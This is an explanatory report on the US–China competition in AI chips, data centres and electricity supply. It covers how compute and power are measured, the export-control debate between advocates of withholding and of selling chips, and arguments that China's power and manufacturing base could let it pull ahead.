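# The United States and China in AI compute and clean energy: who leads, and whether policy has worked

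## What is being compared and how it is measured

The United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI), and much of that competition is over advanced chips, the data centres that hold them and the power plants that supply the data centres. Solar power is one source of that electricity, and the solar industry has its own, longer history of subsidies and trade barriers. Observers disagree about who is ahead, often because they are counting different things.

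*Compute* means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training sets the millions or billions of internal numbers that make up a model, and running it (inference) produces answers for users. Both take a vast amount of arithmetic. The research institute Epoch AI calculated in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training xAI's language model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take about 400,000 years. Developers finish in months by running tens of thousands of specialised chips at once.

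An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of those chips, which sit close together so they can exchange data quickly. One standard rack from the American chip designer Nvidia is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. That power turns into heat. Liquid coolant carries the heat away from the chips, and large chillers release it outdoors.

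The electricity comes from the public grid, from generators on the site (mostly gas turbines) or from both. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put the consumption of all data centres, AI and otherwise, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected 950 by 2030, around 3% of world demand. A country's solar farms mostly help AI by adding to the general electricity supply, and their connection to any particular data centre is often indirect. Microsoft, for example, plans a 250-megawatt solar project as part of its Mount Pleasant data centre in Wisconsin, but Epoch AI notes that the panels will not supply the site and will instead match some of the gas power it uses with carbon-free power elsewhere.

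### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The *logic die*, or processor, does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies beside it, called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), hold a model's data and feed it to the processor quickly. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon containing thousands of fine wires. Joining all these parts into one device is called *packaging*. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's Blackwell chip as combining two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

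A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing. It determines how densely a factory can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Nodes are usually named by a number of nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser generations. A chipmaker limited to an older node can still raise performance by making dies larger or putting more of them in a package. But a die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, larger dies are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them, and a package with more parts has more ways to fail.

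Different companies do these jobs. Nvidia designs AI chips, as do Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists only one supplier of these machines, ASML of the Netherlands. Most of the HBM comes from three memory makers, including SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea.

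China's leading chip designer is Huawei. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for it, and CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, has begun to produce HBM. Export restrictions keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones.

Epoch AI estimates that a factory makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before, when the HBM is already available. A shortage of any one of these inputs delays the whole chip. HBM is currently scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

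### Counting compute

A plain count of chips misleads, because a new AI chip can do many times the work of one from a few years ago. Analysts therefore convert chips into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is to divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, it has 50,000 H100e. The H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so in full:

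H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline figure. Epoch AI halves those figures before converting them; without this step, a chip's computing power would be counted twice over. The choice of 8-bit numbers matters less, because a chip can generally process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. For the same reason, the 8-bit measure usually agrees with the one used in American export rules, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.

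H100e measures performance on paper, and its most serious omission is probably *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's stored numbers repeatedly, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of that time waiting. The standard example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It has little arithmetic power but a lot of bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts each H20 as about 0.15 H100e, yet considers it arguably more powerful than an H100 for running finished models. Similarly, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, but the extra memory adds nothing to its H100e.

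H100e also leaves out networking and software. Large training runs use so many chips that the links between them can become the bottleneck, and immature software leaves chips idle even when the links are fast. Both problems lower *utilisation*, the share of peak speed a system achieves in practice. A cluster of 100,000 H100e at 30% utilisation does the same work as 60,000 H100e at 50%. H100e is a reasonable guide to how much arithmetic a country could do but a weaker guide to how many users it could serve, especially when many of its chips are unusual designs like the H20.

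Comparisons also depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's sales figures cover chips that are delivered and ready to install, some of which may wait months for a building or a power connection, and the figures do not subtract chips that owners have retired. A chip's owner may also not be the one who benefits from it, because *remote access* lets a company use chips in another country's data centre over a network without taking delivery of them. "A country's compute" might then mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its companies can use, and these three numbers can be very different. All three are estimates, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's chip database span a factor of about two, so a lead of 20 or 30% on such figures would mean very little.

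### Counting electricity

AI capacity can also be measured by power, with the advantage that data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images, counts the chillers and fans outside, and uses the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

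These estimates are meant to measure *IT power*, the electricity supplied to a data centre's computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The distinction matters because companies and journalists quote power figures for different parts of the same site. If a data centre's AI chips draw 100 megawatts at full load, Epoch AI's ratios for recent Nvidia equipment imply that its servers, including the chips, draw 153 megawatts. Network switches and other computing equipment raise the total to about 174 megawatts, which is the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring the whole facility to about 244 megawatts. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore have only 0.4 gigawatts of chips. It will also seldom draw the full gigawatt, since average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

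A power plant's capacity also differs from its output. *Nameplate capacity* is what a plant could produce at full output, measured in watts, while the electricity it actually produces over time is measured in watt-hours. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, from the US government's energy statistics agency (the EIA), gives the example of a generator with one megawatt of capacity. It produces one megawatt-hour if it runs at full power for an hour, and half a megawatt-hour if it runs at half power. The *capacity factor* is the ratio of a plant's actual output to the maximum possible over the same period.

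Solar has a low capacity factor because panels make nothing at night and less under cloud. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme set up under the IEA, estimates that the 2,974 gigawatts of panels installed worldwide at the end of 2025 could generate about 3,378 terawatt-hours a year. That is 13% of what they would make at full output around the clock, and the programme calls its estimate optimistic. A gigawatt of solar therefore adds far less energy than a gigawatt of power plant that runs day and night. Factories also have nameplate capacities, and they too may produce less. A factory able to make ten gigawatts of panels a year may make five if orders are short.

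### From silicon to the grid

Most solar panels pass through four stages of manufacture, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Basics* describes in detail.

1. **Polysilicon.** A chemical plant purifies silicon, originally from quartz sand, to at least 99.999999%. In the most familiar method, a silicon-bearing gas flows over a hot silicon filament, and the filament slowly grows into a thick rod.
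2. **Wafers.** A factory melts the polysilicon, draws a large crystal (an ingot) out of the melt and slices it into thin wafers with diamond-coated wire.
3. **Cells.** Chemical treatment roughens each wafer so that it absorbs more light. Further steps add small amounts of other elements that give the cell its electrical properties, and then printed silver contacts to collect the current.
4. **Modules.** An assembly plant wires dozens of cells together, seals them between protective sheets and adds a frame. The result is the finished panel.

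These stages usually take place in separate factories and often in separate countries, so the term "solar manufacturing capacity" is ambiguous. A country that can make 50 gigawatts of modules a year but only 5 gigawatts of cells would have to import nine-tenths of its cells to run its module factories at full capacity. Thin-film panels, a less common type, are an exception because one factory typically makes them from start to finish.

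Solar panels produce direct current (dc) and the grid carries alternating current (ac), so a solar farm needs inverters to convert one into the other. Its capacity can be measured in dc at the panels or in ac at the inverters. Developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity, because panels are cheap and seldom reach their peak output. Most large plants built in recent years have a dc-to-ac ratio between about 1.1 and 1.5, though IEA PVPS gives the example of an Indian project with batteries that has 600 megawatts of panels and 350 megawatts of grid output. The EIA's *Solar plants typically install more panel capacity relative to their inverter capacity* (2018) notes that official figures for American operating capacity are in ac. IEA PVPS converts everything to dc. Both measures are valid, but a comparison between countries has to use the same one for each. Of the 698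 gigawatts of new solar that IEA PVPS estimates the world installed in 2025, about 65 come from its experts' conversion of ac figures into dc, mainly for big plants in China.

### What "ahead" can mean

Even with consistent units, a country can be measured by its *stock*, the compute or power capacity it has installed, or its *flow*, the amount it makes, buys or builds in a year. Suppose country A starts with one million H100e and its stock grows by 20% a year, while country B starts with 100,000 and grows by 50%. In the first year A adds 200,000 H100e and B adds 50,000, so A leads in both stock and flow even though B has the higher growth rate.

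| End of year | A (thousand H100e) | B (thousand H100e) | A's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 150 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 3,583 | 1,709 | 1,875 |
| 11 | 7,430 | 8,650 | −1,220 |

After one year, A has the larger stock and has added four times as many H100e as B, but B is growing much faster in percentage terms. The ratio of A's stock to B's has fallen from 10:1 to 8:1, while the absolute gap has widened. The gap keeps widening until the seventh year, and B overtakes A in the eleventh. An advocate for either country could pick an accurate number from the first two rows and claim that their country is winning. That projection of B overtaking A assumes that both growth rates hold for a decade, which one year of data cannot establish.

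Governments try to change the flows, and through them the stocks, with three kinds of policy. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Subsidies and tariffs favour domestic producers by lowering their costs or taxing competing imports. The United States has had tariffs on Chinese solar cells and panels since 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of Trade and Policy Measures for U.S. Solar Manufacturing*. Public investment puts state money into companies, factories or infrastructure, sometimes in exchange for part ownership.

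## The American dispute: withhold chips from China or sell them

In October 2022 the United States barred the export to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020. Nvidia kept selling weaker chips there, including the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). On December 8, 2025 it announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia itself pulled back in November 2026, saying it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

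The two camps agree on more than these reversals suggest. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling. In an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, transcribed in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said the United States was "generations ahead" on chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-known advocate of withholding. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* also starts from an American lead. Both men want most of the world to build on American technology, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China would protect the lead or give it away.

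### The case for withholding

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of compute, and China already has the other ingredients.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips to replace American ones before AI becomes powerful enough to shift the balance between states.
3. A lead of a year or two at that point would bring large military and scientific advantages, possibly lasting ones.
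4. The United States should therefore refuse to sell China advanced chips, and should close the other routes by which Chinese companies get them.

The argument for withholding chips depends on China being unable to replace them in time. If Huawei could supply Chinese developers by 2028, withholding Nvidia's chips would delay China very little, and Nvidia would lose the sales.

Chris McGuire gives the most detailed numbers in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and that the American lead therefore depends on chips alone. The compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a developer that could match the largest run today but got no more chips would have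 about 6% of the compute needed to match the largest run two years later.

Amodei's essay responds to the objection that Chinese developers can make do with fewer chips. He wrote it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that came close to American ones on some tasks and reportedly cost far less to train. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and then someone finds a trick that doubles efficiency. The same result now costs $5 million, but companies still spend $10 million because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. Once the trick spreads, whoever has more chips gains more from it. Amodei also pointed out that DeepSeek was not especially short of chips at the time. It reportedly had 50,000 from the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American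 developers had.

That reply works well for efficiency tricks that everyone learns, but less well for a lead in models, since ideas flow to China too. Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) puts American models only "several months" ahead, despite the much larger gap in compute. Anthropic blames smuggling and remote access, which give Chinese developers the use of restricted chips, and *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping these workarounds would widen the gap in models if they explain why it is narrow, but might not widen it much if Chinese researchers are simply good at using limited hardware.

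#### Three million H200s

McGuire argues against the H200 decision by comparing what Nvidia could ship with what China could make. He calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029.

Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the hypothetical shipment would be three million H100e. In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, double his median assumption. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about 80% of the H200's processing performance on paper, and the models planned for 2026 have less. Two million chips would therefore equal at most 1.6 million H100e, about half the shipment. The later date depends on McGuire's guess that Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, and on Huawei's published plans, which don't include a chip that beats the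 H200 until the end of 2027.

The figure of three million H200s is the weaker number because it is an assumption about sales, not a forecast. That would be a great many chips for Nvidia, which McGuire expects to make 6.75 million of all kinds in 2026. He defends the assumption by noting that the shipment would be only about 9% of Nvidia's output by computing power, whereas China provided 20 to 25% of its revenue before the controls. He also leaves out Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals and any chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. A shipment of one million H200s would be smaller than Huawei's output in the high scenario, but still a big addition.

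If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared three million chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as large as the biggest operating when McGuire wrote. He expects them to start building abroad as well, where he found no large AI data centre owned by a Chinese company.

#### What a lead is supposed to buy

Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, though it offers no calculation for that range. It argues that even a lead this short would matter because AI increasingly does AI research. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help design their successors.

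If AI triples the pace of research, a one-year lead amounts to three years of progress at the old pace. The rival gets the same boost a year later, so it may still be only one year behind, but the gap between what the two countries' models can do at any given moment grows. Amodei also raises the possibility that a temporary lead could become durable, though this is the most speculative part of the case.

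The military claim is more concrete. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model a few months before Anthropic did, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

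House testimony from January 2026, published by the think tank FDD (2026), gives a much broader list of what H200 sales would improve, which includes nuclear weapons, surveillance, electronic warfare, biowarfare and combat simulation. These uses probably differ a lot in how many chips they need. A military can run a finished model on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, and a ban on bulk sales would hardly keep that many out of China, though the ban could affect how good the model was.

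Amodei fears parity in AI almost as much as Chinese superiority. If both countries had equally powerful systems, he argues, China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and combine them with its larger industrial base. He says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. Chip controls probably can't separate the two, since the same chips are used for both.

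Anthropic also argues for withholding chips on safety grounds. Developers in a close race may release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable American lead would ease that pressure and, the company believes, give the United States more leverage in talks with China about AI risks.

### The case for selling

Huang's argument begins with software. Developers do not use an AI chip directly. They write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and with the hundreds of software libraries built on it. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code, retrain its engineers and find substitutes for tools that others wrote for Nvidia. The more people use a platform, the more tools it attracts and the costlier it becomes to leave. The whole argument can be put like this:

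1. Developers build on one company's chips and software, and switching is slow and expensive.
2. As long as they can buy good American chips, Chinese developers will keep choosing them, and Huawei will have fewer customers.
3. If they cannot, Huawei will have the Chinese market to itself, grow on the proceeds and then compete abroad.
4. The United States can sell to China and still stay ahead, provided that American companies get the best chips first and in the largest numbers.
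5. The government should therefore license the sale of competitive chips to China and hold back the most advanced.

The argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on the United States assumes that Chinese developers would keep choosing American chips. If they bought H200s only until Huawei's chips improved, the United States would have supplied the compute without making them dependent.

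Huang cites 5G, the mobile network technology, as a precedent. In the CSIS interview he said that policies meant to isolate Huawei left it without competition for a billion Chinese phone users. That gave it the scale to sell cheaply, and it exported its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He expects the same to happen with AI. He said China has about half of the world's AI researchers and is "well ahead" in models that anyone can download. If Chinese developers tune those models for Huawei's chips, a company in Indonesia or Kenya that wants to run them has a reason to buy the chips too.

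The comparison is partly apt, because AI chips and phone networks both reward whoever gets established first. But Huawei could make as much 5G equipment as it could sell, whereas its AI chips are scarce even in China. While that shortage lasts, every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese developers. Huang thinks this is already changing. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, an interview from May 2026, he said that Huawei had just had a record year, was exporting, and was "flourishing in our absence". That claim weakens his own case, because a country with all the chips it needs would have little reason to become dependent on Nvidia.

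He also says that profits from China would fund research on the next generation of chips, which American companies would get first, and that a richer technology industry would support a stronger military. The money could be considerable. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, ABC News reports. But when Nvidia can barely meet American demand, as McGuire says was the case in late 2025, most chips sold to China would otherwise have been sold in the United States, so the extra revenue is small. The argument would be much stronger if Nvidia had chips to spare.

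#### How the argument became policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made exporting the *American AI technology stack* a national aim. The stack consists of chips, software, models and applications sold together, and the reasoning is that customers who adopt all of it will find it hard to switch away. But the plan directs these exports at allies and partners, and it calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Anthropic quotes the plan approvingly. The dispute is over whether the same reasoning applies to selling to China.

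When the administration let H20 sales resume that July, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued that Nvidia's less advanced chips would stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using it to grow abroad. McGuire says concern about Huawei was also part of the reason the administration approved H200 sales in December. The H200 was a compromise, better than anything Huawei was selling but a generation behind what American companies could buy. The administration refused to license the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip designed for China. The H200 approval also came with conditions, including adequate supply in the United States.

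Huang supports some limits on sales. In Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, he says that he supports export controls and wants American companies to have "the best and the most and first". A year later he told House committees that national security required boundaries, but that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry. In his Senate testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) kept the general principles of supplying American technology to the world and the most advanced chips to America first, but left out the case for selling to China.

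Neither Sacks nor Huang has resolved a tension in this compromise. The chips have to be good and plentiful to keep developers from switching to Huawei, but China needs the same chips to train better models. A few thousand H200s would do little harm and create no dependence, while a few million might create dependence but eliminate most of the advantage that the controls were meant to preserve.

### Who stands to gain

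Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and critics say this explains its position. Oren Cass, of the think tank American Compass, told Congress that executives who put short-term profit ahead of the national interest had reshaped American policy, and named Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the most prominent of them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding chips, though it is less often noticed. It competes with Chinese developers, whose cheaper models limit what it can charge. In the future that its essay recommends, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic would benefit from that, and from having fewer rivals for scarce chips. The FDD testimony openly lists the threat to hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment among its reasons to block the H200.

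A scandal has since given those who want to withhold chips an advantage in Congress. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid questions about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, and he told the Senate that he had never given her confidential information. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, including one that would give Congress more power over sales. These events don't show whether Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia if they could.

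### Where the two sides part

Huang and McGuire disagree about how fast China can replace American chips. Huang told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%, so it would soon catch up. Even in his high scenario, McGuire projects that Huawei's output of computing power will fall as a share of Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

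If Chinese output starts at McGuire's figure of 5% of American output and grows at Huang's rates, doubling each year while American output grows by 25%, the two would meet after six or seven years, in about 2032. Even this optimistic projection leaves a large gap in 2028. But Huang was comparing whole semiconductor industries, which make many products besides AI chips. By his own account, Nvidia also doubled its production of AI chips in 2025, and each generation is more powerful than the last. If both countries' output doubles each year, China's stays at 5% of America's and the absolute gap keeps growing.

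The camps also disagree about what drives that progress. Anthropic notes that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. Pottinger (2026), in testimony to the House, cited an estimated $145 billion in Chinese state support since 2014, plus nearly $70 billion set aside in December 2025, and took this as a sign of desperation. On that view, China will build its own industry whatever chips the United States sells it. Huang would answer that subsidies cannot replace customers, because a chipmaker learns from demanding buyers' complaints and earns money from their repeat orders. Both could be right, in which case selling chips to China would slow Huawei but not stop it.

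The case for selling is weakest in its assumption that Chinese buyers would stay dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government can restrict what they buy. By December 2025 it had blocked imports of Nvidia's H20. McGuire thinks the ban was almost certainly a tactic to negotiate for better chips, but it might equally have been meant to guarantee customers for Huawei. Neither motive suggests lasting dependence. If China was negotiating, it wants the chips for their computing power, and if it was protecting Huawei, it will limit how many its companies buy.

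Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's and Huawei's chips at the same time. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge" difference and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. Washington has also given Chinese buyers a reason to keep an alternative to Nvidia, because it cut off their access to the H20 in April 2025 and restored it in July. The best evidence for Huang's position would be Chinese developers choosing Nvidia's chips year after year while Huawei's were freely available and the Chinese government did not interfere, but those conditions have not yet existed together.

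**How long the lead has to last**

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's essay of May 2026 is set in 2028. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, asks why the date changed. It also challenges the assumption that actions in such a short window will decide the competition.

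How much the other disagreements matter depends on when AI transforms military power. If that happens by 2028, Huawei would be too late if it caught up in 2032, and its share of the chip market in Indonesia is a minor concern. Withholding chips then looks sensible even if it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If that takes until 2040, the controls have to hold for well over a decade against a Chinese government willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and a protected Huawei has time to become the competitor Huang fears.

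## The case that China is pulling ahead through power and manufacturing

Huang and Amodei both start from an American lead in chips, but other observers doubt that this lead will decide the contest. They argue that chips improve every year and the ability to make good ones spreads, while power grids, factories and the construction industry behind them take decades to develop. In their view, China already has these, so it can wait until its chips are good enough and will then overtake the United States by building faster.

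Some investors are already acting on parts of this argument. In Gordon's *China could be the ‘big winner’ in the AI race* (2026), a Fortune article, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies says the bank has reduced its exposure to American technology and calls China "the big winner in this tech war". He cites China's power generation, its wider adoption of AI and the valuation of its companies. Valuation is a reason to buy Chinese shares, but it has no bearing on who will have the better AI.

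### Power in place of better chips

A data centre with inefficient chips can match one with efficient chips if it has more of them and enough electricity to run them. According to a summary on the website AllMind, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese AI chips are about 25% as efficient as American ones. A Chinese data centre would then need four gigawatts to match an American one that uses one gigawatt. China may have enough electricity to do this. Gordon cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the country will have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres will need.

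The price of electricity matters as well as the quantity. Henry He, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu, says that electricity can cost as little as five cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces such as Ningxia, against 40 cents in some parts of the United States. At those prices, a Chinese data centre that used four kilowatt-hours for work an American one did with one would pay 20 cents, half the American bill. But American developers also look for cheap sites, and any that paid less than 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would have the lower bill. If Chinese chips became 50% as efficient as American ones, which Bernstein thinks they could by 2035, that threshold would fall to ten cents.

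He also says that power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference. Even free electricity would therefore cut that cost by only about a third, and the cost of the chips matters at least as much. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 report by Chan, Yu and colleagues at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, estimates that Chinese chips could cost 30 to 60% less to buy and run than Nvidia's for the same amount of power. It also finds that the best Chinese chips can match Nvidia's on the cost of each token, the word fragment that language models read and write.

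That comparison covers only the Nvidia chips available in China. The bank estimates that leading Chinese chips outperform the H20 by 50 to 150% on one DeepSeek model, but that none produces more than about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with 5,899 for Nvidia's older-generation H200.

Mass production gives China a clearer advantage in machines that use AI. Baidu's robotaxis can break even in Wuhan at a fare of one yuan (15 US cents) per mile, He says, and cheap Chinese parts let the company fit both cameras and laser sensors, while American firms have had to choose between them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes the country as the default supplier of infrastructure for "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles. China also controls much of the supply of the magnets and batteries that rival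 manufacturers need. These advantages don't give China better AI models, but it could sell the machines even if they run on models made elsewhere.

### Models as a commodity

Chinese developers give away many of their best models as *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Rhodium Group thinks China chose this strategy because of constraints, which the firm attributes largely to American export controls. The models spread quickly because they are cheap, and users who adopt them have less reason to pay for American ones.

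Andy Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, takes this reasoning furthest. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026), he argues that AI models are fairly easy to make and that recent Chinese releases have closed the perceived gap with American ones. He expects models to become a commodity "like steel or aluminium", with suppliers competing on cost. Xie considers electricity the main cost, so he expects the country with the most and cheapest electricity to win. He puts the lifetime cost of Chinese solar power at about two cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Sending that power from the western deserts to the industrial east can easily double the cost, so he would build data centres beside the solar farms.

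The aluminium comparison is useful because smelters tend to locate where power is cheap, but any country can buy a smelter, whereas export controls limit who can buy the best AI chips. Baidu's 35% figure shows that electricity is a large cost but not the main one. Data centres also run all night, so they need more than two-cent solar power. AI models aren't interchangeable yet, since the strongest are still American and, as Amodei points out, customers will pay much more for a smarter model.

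Even if Xie is right, the winner may not gain much. Christopher Wood of Jefferies, who is optimistic about China, expects developers of language models to end up like utilities, with heavy investment and poor returns. The Chinese developer MiniMax had a net loss of $1.8 billion on revenue of $79 million in 2025. Wood thinks the gains will go to companies that build cheap applications on top of the models, and those companies could be anywhere, including the United States, because open-weight models are free to download.

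### The "electron gap"

The best-known American statement of the power argument comes from OpenAI. It used the phrase "electron gap" in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a September policy blueprint, and again in an October 27 letter to the White House science office. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the government to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. *Seizing the AI opportunity*, the company's public post about the letter, calls electrons "the new oil" and says that China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

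Those figures are for nameplate capacity. The September blueprint also puts China's share of the growth in the world's electricity at more than half and the United States' share at 12%. China's lead on that measure is still very large, at a little over four to one, compared with more than eight to one for capacity.

In its letter, OpenAI takes an American advantage for granted and warns that it will not last if a "regulatory chokehold" keeps the country from building power plants (quoted in Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). The company would benefit directly from the remedies it proposes. Faster permits and new transmission lines would help to power its data centre sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, which are meant to add nearly seven gigawatts. OpenAI also asks for a wider tax credit, direct funding for makers of grid equipment and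 a strategic reserve of raw materials. Shortly afterwards, its chief financial officer suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of data centres, a remark she soon withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI's interest gives it a reason to present a power shortage as a threat to national security, though it doesn't make the company's figures wrong.

Chinese state media make much the same argument, but they hope China will win. In September, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026). Its reporters visited Sugon 8000, a computing cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors, and argued that each country's AI industry is limited by its weakest part, which in America is electricity. China can move power across the country on 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, while American developers wait for grid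 connections and face local opposition that blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects in 2025.

The newspaper cites an estimate that American grid operators will serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 gigawatts that data centre developers have requested. This is less alarming than it seems, because 28% would be at least 280 gigawatts. That is more than twice the 133 gigawatts or so that, Goldman Sachs's estimate implies, all the world's data centres will need in 2030.

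*The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an opinion article published in November by the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, presents China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme as a coordinated answer to AI's demand for electricity. The programme moves work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models, to western provinces, where building and running a data centre costs 50 to 70% of what it does in the east. Pochelyntsev notes that American data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. He also concedes that about 70% of the electricity used by China's data centres comes from coal, so the country's power advantage does not come mainly from clean energy so far.

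"Even the most advanced chips are useless without a reliable power supply," he writes. But a reliable power supply is also useless for AI without chips. In the barrel comparison, China's shortest stave is its supply of advanced chips, so longer staves elsewhere don't let the barrel hold more.

### A one-point lead

In December 2026, news reports gave the result of a Morgan Stanley scorecard as China 73, United States 72. The scorecard covers nine factors, probably the same nine that Chan and colleagues used in April to compare the two industries on a scale of 0 to 10:

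- wafer manufacturing, the making of the chips themselves
- chip packaging
- memory, including HBM
- server systems
- optical networking
- software optimisation for language models
- data centre space
- power supply
- policy support

The two countries average 8.1 and 8.0 across nine equally weighted factors. Moving a single point from one country to the other on any factor would reverse the result. With equal weights, having room for data centres also counts as much as being able to make the chips that go in them.

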